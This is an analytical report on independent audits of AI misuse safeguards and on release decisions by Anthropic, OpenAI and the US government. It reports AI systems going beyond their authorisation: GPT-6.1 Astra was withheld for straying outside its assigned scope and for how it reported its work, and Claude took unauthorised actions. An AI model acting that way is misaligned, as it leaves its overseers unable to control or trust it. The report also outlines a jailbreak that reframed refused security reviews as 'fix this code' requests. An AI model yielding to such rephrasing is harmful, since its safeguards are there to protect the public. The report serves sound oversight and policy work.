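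OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so. The reviewers assessed the monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July and published on 22 October, after OpenAI had expanded the system. A developer that makes important changes at random, about once a month on average, has only about a 5% chance of making none in three months. By October, the findings were better evidence of how carefully OpenAI had built the earlier system than of how well the current one worked.

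In November, METR published an analysis that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had given METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers, but then redacted a lot. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

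### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

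Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague, except in a few stated categories. One is model architecture, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will try to share architectural details after an internal review if the question is important enough. METR's other researchers cannot see the team's work.

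OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms vary, and Apollo has published its own. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can publicly dispute the redactions |
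| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Similar to that of employees, but no customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, model architecture | Similar to the second tier |
| OpenAI (Apollo Research) | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems; approved staff | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

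Press reports differ on how much access each evaluator has at Anthropic. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". In October, only METR had that level of access. SecureBio was in the first tier, and Anthropic was still working out what Faculty, Accenture's AI business, could see and report. Anthropic may have widened access since then, or Johnson may have merged the tiers.

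SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. That subject is closer to misuse safeguards than the subjects of METR's published reviews, but in October SecureBio had the weakest right to publish of the evaluators. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's pledge. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that they do not have the employee-level access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages.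 If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But auditors often learn what to look for from unplanned conversations, and these rules make those conversations harder to have.

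The programme also covers only a limited part of the safeguards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. This work could reveal dangers that the expected-harm calculation omits, such as agents that attack other companies. It will not measure how many criminals get past an identity check or how likely someone is to steal the weights.

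### Laws and the White House accord

A law can give auditors a standard to check a company against. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice for general-purpose models. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets stated criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use, and it sets fines of up to USD 1 million for each breach. It is unclear what counts as a breach, and a company can reduce its risk of fines by promising less in its framework.

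Brundage and colleagues judge that SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security but only partly cover deliberate misuse, while the EU code fully covers both. A developer could satisfy the state laws and still leave some misuse safeguards out of its framework. The maximum fine under SB-53 is about the price of one AAL-2 audit, so the fine alone gives a large company little reason to pay for audits.

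The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, provides for independent assessments of their safety controls. The accord is voluntary and contains no clear instructions on how OpenAI and the other signatories should carry out the assessments. In an open letter, more than 200 researchers have asked for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for auditors against retaliation.

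Under these voluntary arrangements, an evaluator who finds a serious flaw can report it to the company and often, subject to redactions, to the public. The reported terms include no power to stop a release. The developer still makes that decision, unless it has committed in advance to delaying a release after certain findings.

Amodei wants legislation that requires risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, and that limits the pace of AI development. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested a new law could let a federal centre determine when a pause in development is warranted. Auditors would then presumably supply the evidence, and a public official would decide. This division seems sensible because stopping a release involves weighing benefits and judging which risks are acceptable, and a technical auditor has no mandate to do that for the public.

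### Who pays the auditors and who chooses them

An auditor who needs a company's money has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The problem could be worse in frontier AI, where there are only a few clients. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, earn money from several sources and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. From AAL-3 upwards, an auditor's funding would have to come from someone other than the audited company.

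Donors or a shared industry fund could pay instead. Anthropic's conditions already exclude evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about USD 71 million in six months, enough for roughly 70 audits at the lowest AAL-2 price.

An evaluator with outside funding still depends on the company for access, and may lose its next invitation if it publishes a damaging report. Experts quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose a body that inspects auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Requiring companies to give public reasons for dismissing an auditor would also help.

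### Secrecy and the right to publish

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said the sources' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports and only redacted confidential information.

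A company can influence a report without affecting its conclusions. When OpenAI prepared the final report on the Hugging Face incident, it changed the structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A published description of a weak filter helps attackers, and rivals can copy training methods. For misuse safeguards, an auditor could publish the result and keep the method confidential. The public would learn, for example, that skilled testers needed 30 hours to find a universal jailbreak, but not what it was. Evaluators should at least be free to say that a company has redacted something and whether they agree with the redaction, as METR can at Anthropic.

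Auditors who hold such secrets become targets. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its public systems. It believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. AISI wrote in October that it had made its evaluations more secure but still had work to do.

### Too few auditors

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a small team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave important areas unexamined. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners and have had decades to develop the process. In the same article,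 John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

An audit team of six can do useful work if it has a narrow question and states what it did not examine. It could run seeded test accounts against a trusted-access programme, for instance, but could hardly verify the security of a company's model weights at the same time. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialists for each area, and hope automation will take over some of the monitoring.

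Measures to protect secrets can worsen the shortage of evaluators. The companies have discussed a rule that would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but two developers would need two teams. It would also prevent evaluators from comparing safeguards across companies, which is one of the main benefits Brundage and colleagues expect from auditing.

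### Passing the test without being safe

A developer that knows the test can train a model to pass it or adjust a filter to the test's questions. The UK institute therefore keeps the details of its methods confidential, according to techUK (2024). Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should set their own criteria and work in an environment where the company can't watch or influence their tests. But outsiders can't check a secret test for errors. Auditors could reduce this problem by publishing tests once they have replaced them.

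Even a well-designed audit can mislead readers who expect too much from it. Financial auditors have long faced an "expectations gap", because the public thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. The UK institute said early on that it did not intend its evaluations to label a system "safe" or "unsafe".

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For a jailbreak test, auditors could list the model and filter version, the skill and hours of the testers, and the requests they tried. The finding would lapse if the developer changed the filter or someone published a new universal jailbreak. A developer that wanted to keep relying on the result would have to leave the filter unchanged or pay for another test.

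## Release decisions of 2025 and 2026

Safeguards mattered in several release decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI made between May 2025 and November 2026. The US government reversed one of these decisions within days. Most of what is publicly known about the decisions comes from the developers.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although it had not established that the model was dangerous. All its earlier models had come out under the baseline level, ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company's policy at the time applied the stricter ASL-3 to any model that had reached a capability threshold or had not yet been shown to be far enough below one. Anthropic had not yet shown this for Opus 4 and the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

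ASL-3 set seven criteria for safeguards against persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic's report on how it met them presented automated tests, red-teaming and an assessment of how well the company could respond to new jailbreaks. The large-scale human red-teaming had tested earlier versions of the classifiers. Versions closer to release went through automated tests and further red-teaming, some of it by participants in a bug bounty. Anthropic itself then decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

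No law required any of this. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* describes Anthropic's policy as one of the few constraints on any AI company. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found no public definition in the May 2025 version of the policy. Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4, but outsiders could hardly check this without a definition.

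### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners working on cyber defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Outside evidence of the model's ability was fairly strong, since AISI had watched it complete the 32-step network attack in six of ten runs.

Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's explanation for the restriction. Amodei said Anthropic had models of this class in February but waited until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards, to make one generally available. He said Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting. His account is hard to check because he was defending the company against a critic, and a developer can have several reasons for holding a model back.

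Anthropic's policy did not require the restriction. Anterola and colleagues point out that version 2.2 left the cyber threshold and its safeguards undecided, and that version 3.0 dropped the cyber category. Anthropic continued to test cyber ability but had not committed to act on the results.

Only defenders had access to the model for about two months. This was shorter than the 12 to 24 weeks that worked best in the game by Landolt and colleagues, although the filters on the later public version could have extended their advantage if they held. By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

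### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described it as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. Who could use each form therefore depended entirely on its safeguards.

Fable 5 has classifiers for cyberattacks, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. When one of them blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic deliberately set the cyber classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, and called this a safety margin.

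SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked only on specific, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreaks. The firm 10a Labs tried for 20 hours to create ransomware with Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards but failed.

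If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, 1,000 hours without one shows with 95% confidence that the average time to find one is above about 330 hours. AISI's specialists needed six hours for GPT-5.5. However, the skill of the bounty's participants is unknown, and 100 attempts an hour suggests that many attempts were automated or slight variations. The 20-hour test is weak evidence by itself, because a team that needed seven hours on average would still find nothing in 20 hours about 6% of the time.

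AISI, the US government and private organisations also tested the safeguards before launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that these tests and the company's own took thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak, but that someone will probably find one eventually. Anthropic justified the release by arguing that broad jailbreaks would take substantial resources to develop and that monitoring would catch them quickly. To make monitoring possible, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

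These tests covered only part of the misuse in the expected-harm estimate. In July, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should block, including ransomware, malware and exploit development. Fraud and scams without malware are outside their scope, though other classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. Anterola and colleagues estimate, without citing sources, that business email fraud accounts for USD 15 billion of the USD 67.9 billion in expected harm that public access to Mythos Preview would add. If the cyber classifiers stopped everything else and nothing stopped the fraud, exposure would still be 22% of that total, or 15 times the maximum allowable.

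### The US government suspends Fable 5

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called US officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and that nobody had objected.

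Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos but provided no details of the threat. President Trump approved the restriction, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

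Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., three days after the launch.

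The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

The order was also poorly suited to the alleged problem. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, whatever their nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationalities, the order would have left Fable 5 available to American criminals.

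### How serious the jailbreak was

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She appeared to be the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. When they asked for a security review, Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

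Moussouris argues that this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), calls it a bypass, but one that allowed only routine defensive work. It adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Both descriptions may refer to the same output, because a script that tests a repair often has to try the attack.

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the technique gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic warned that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

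The government's side is known mainly through unnamed officials and sources. One source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. An official said the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the level set by Mythos. On this view, even a small gap in Fable's filters mattered, because only the filters kept the public from Mythos-level hacking ability. But Anthropic said the Amazon technique did not unlock that ability, and the government published no evidence that it did.

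More than a hundred security experts called on the government to lift the controls (Techzine's *Fix this code*). Moussouris acknowledged that the colleagues who signed an open letter had not read the paper, so the letter was evidence of how much they valued the model for defence, not an independent check of the jailbreak. Anthropic also chose Moussouris as reviewer, although she described the experiment in enough detail for others to repeat it.

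The technical evidence favours Anthropic, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Anthropic responded too slowly. A developer whose case for release depends on quickly shutting down jailbreaks needs to show that it can do so when a credible report arrives.

### What changed before access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. At a 99% block rate, an attacker making independent attempts would have an even chance of getting at least one answer through after about 69 attempts, although Anthropic says such answers may lack the detail an attacker needs. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which partly confirms Moussouris's prediction that any fix would make the model worse for defenders.

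CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is unclear why the old safeguards justified a suspension and the new ones justified lifting it.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks and said it was setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can report to this programme without a confidentiality agreement, whereas Anthropic still requires one for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the risk from those weapons is no smaller than the cyber risk.

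The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, after concluding that appropriate safeguards were in place (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first because only approved organisations could use it. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

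Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick on "diversion risks", the risk that a controlled product reaches people who should not have it. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

The dispute also led Anthropic to draft a scale for grading jailbreaks, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. It combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest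 grade regardless of the others. The Amazon technique would presumably get that grade, given Anthropic's tests of weaker models.

Because the scale compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, the same jailbreak is rated less serious as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would score zero because every scanner detects it. This makes sense for deciding which reports to handle first, but as a release rule it would have the same weakness as any other moving baseline.

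### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber ability and released it in April 2026, with fewer refusals for security workers in its trusted-access programme. AISI found a universal jailbreak, which led OpenAI to change the safeguards but not to withhold the model from the public. AISI could not check the final version.

Thomas and colleagues report that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the US government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order with a voluntary scheme in which developers offer the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them.

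Testers reportedly found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but the government does not appear to have suspended the model over them. Anthropic's model went offline over a much narrower jailbreak. The official's explanation that only Mythos posed a national security threat would account for the difference. It would also mean that the model's capability was the main reason for acting and the quality of its safeguards was secondary.

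OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September despite rating it Critical, but limited its strongest cyber functions to approved organisations. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so any rule that barred release at a given level of capability would have blocked the release.

OpenAI itself rated the model's capability Critical and judged its safeguards adequate. AISI had apparently published nothing on those safeguards by late October, so outsiders had less evidence about them than about GPT-5.5's safeguards.

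### A model withheld because of its own conduct

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its assigned scope and authorisation, or for how it reports its work to the user. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models.

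The stated reason for not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra was neither a dangerous capability nor a weak safeguard against misuse. The model might go beyond its instructions even when an honest customer gave it an ordinary task, so identity checks and jailbreak-resistant filters would not have helped. The expected-harm calculation covers only people who misuse a model, so GPT-6.1 Astra could have passed it and still been unfit for release.

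Anthropic had a similar problem in August, when it paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they could return to their previous roles only after their teams met set criteria (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)).

### The releases that Anthropic postponed

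On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches. The company had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Johnson quotes him.

In the same essay, Amodei announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model. Johnson merges the two and presents the six weeks as a delay to the latest model's release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Scripps News and Lotz, 2026) treats them as separate. Amodei also mentioned a delay to internal use.

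| What Anthropic held back | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers not good enough for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve; no date given |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | Not stated |
| Pretraining of the next model | Better protection of the weights, better alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

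Only the pause in general releases was a judgment on safeguards against misuse. The training delay concerns a model that does not exist yet. Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models.

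The pause in releases is the clearest case of a developer holding models back because its safeguards had not improved as fast as the models' capabilities. This reasoning fits the expected-harm calculation. If a new model would add twice as much harm with public access, then to keep expected harm the same, its safeguards can let through only half as large a share of that harm.

Amodei's account leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check the decision, such as which models were affected, what the standard was and how far the classifiers fell short. Scripps News notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Fable and Mythos, so the pause did not cover everything. Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for only 11 days, and telling new shareholders about postponed products has some downside for the company, which makes the disclosure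 more credible. But the disclosure also supports Anthropic's reputation for caution.

### How the decisions compare

The table leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, because its problem was not misuse, and GPT-5.6, because the government's reasons for requesting the delay are not clear.

| Decision | Who is known to have tested the safeguards | Effect of the safeguard evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, public release | Anthropic and bounty participants | Supported the release |
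| Mythos Preview, partners only | Anthropic | Kept the model from the public |
| Fable 5, public release | Anthropic, AISI, the US government, private testers | Allowed a public version |
| Fable 5, suspension | Amazon | Ended all access |
| Fable 5, return | Anthropic and CAISI | Restored access with a stricter filter |
| GPT-5.5, public release | AISI, but not the final version | Led to repairs, with no change in the verdict |
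| GPT-6 Astra, public release with limits | OpenAI | Shaped the form of release; details unclear |
| General releases postponed in November | Anthropic | Delayed the releases |

Evidence about safeguards changed who could use a model in five of the eight decisions. All five concern Anthropic, and three concern Fable 5, so the count is weak evidence about developers in general. The sample is also not random, because these decisions are public only because a company chose to explain them or a dispute forced disclosure. A developer that released a model despite a poor test result would have little reason to announce it, and one that delayed a launch might never mention it. The true share of release decisions that depend on safeguard evidence could be far higher or lower than five in eight.

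Outsiders tried to break the safeguards in at least five cases, but in none did they publicly confirm that the final version met a stated standard. Fable 5's return came closest to such a confirmation. CAISI tested both versions of its safeguards, but Anthropic reported CAISI's conclusion. AISI's work on GPT-5.5 was more independent, but the institute could not finish it. Amazon made the most influential outside finding, though it had no formal role in the decision and did not publish its report at the time.

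None of the developers appears to have published a minimum score that its safeguards had to reach before release. The figures for Fable 5, such as 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak or a technique blocked in 99% of cases, are test results with no stated passing score. The government also published no minimum score when it suspended the model or when it allowed the model to return. The new severity scale grades individual jailbreaks but has no cutoff for stopping a launch.

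Without a pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether a developer delayed a release because it found its classifiers too weak, because it raised its standard, or because it had a commercial reason to wait. When Anthropic resumes the postponed launches, it could let outsiders tell by publishing the result it had required and how its classifiers performed before and after the pause.
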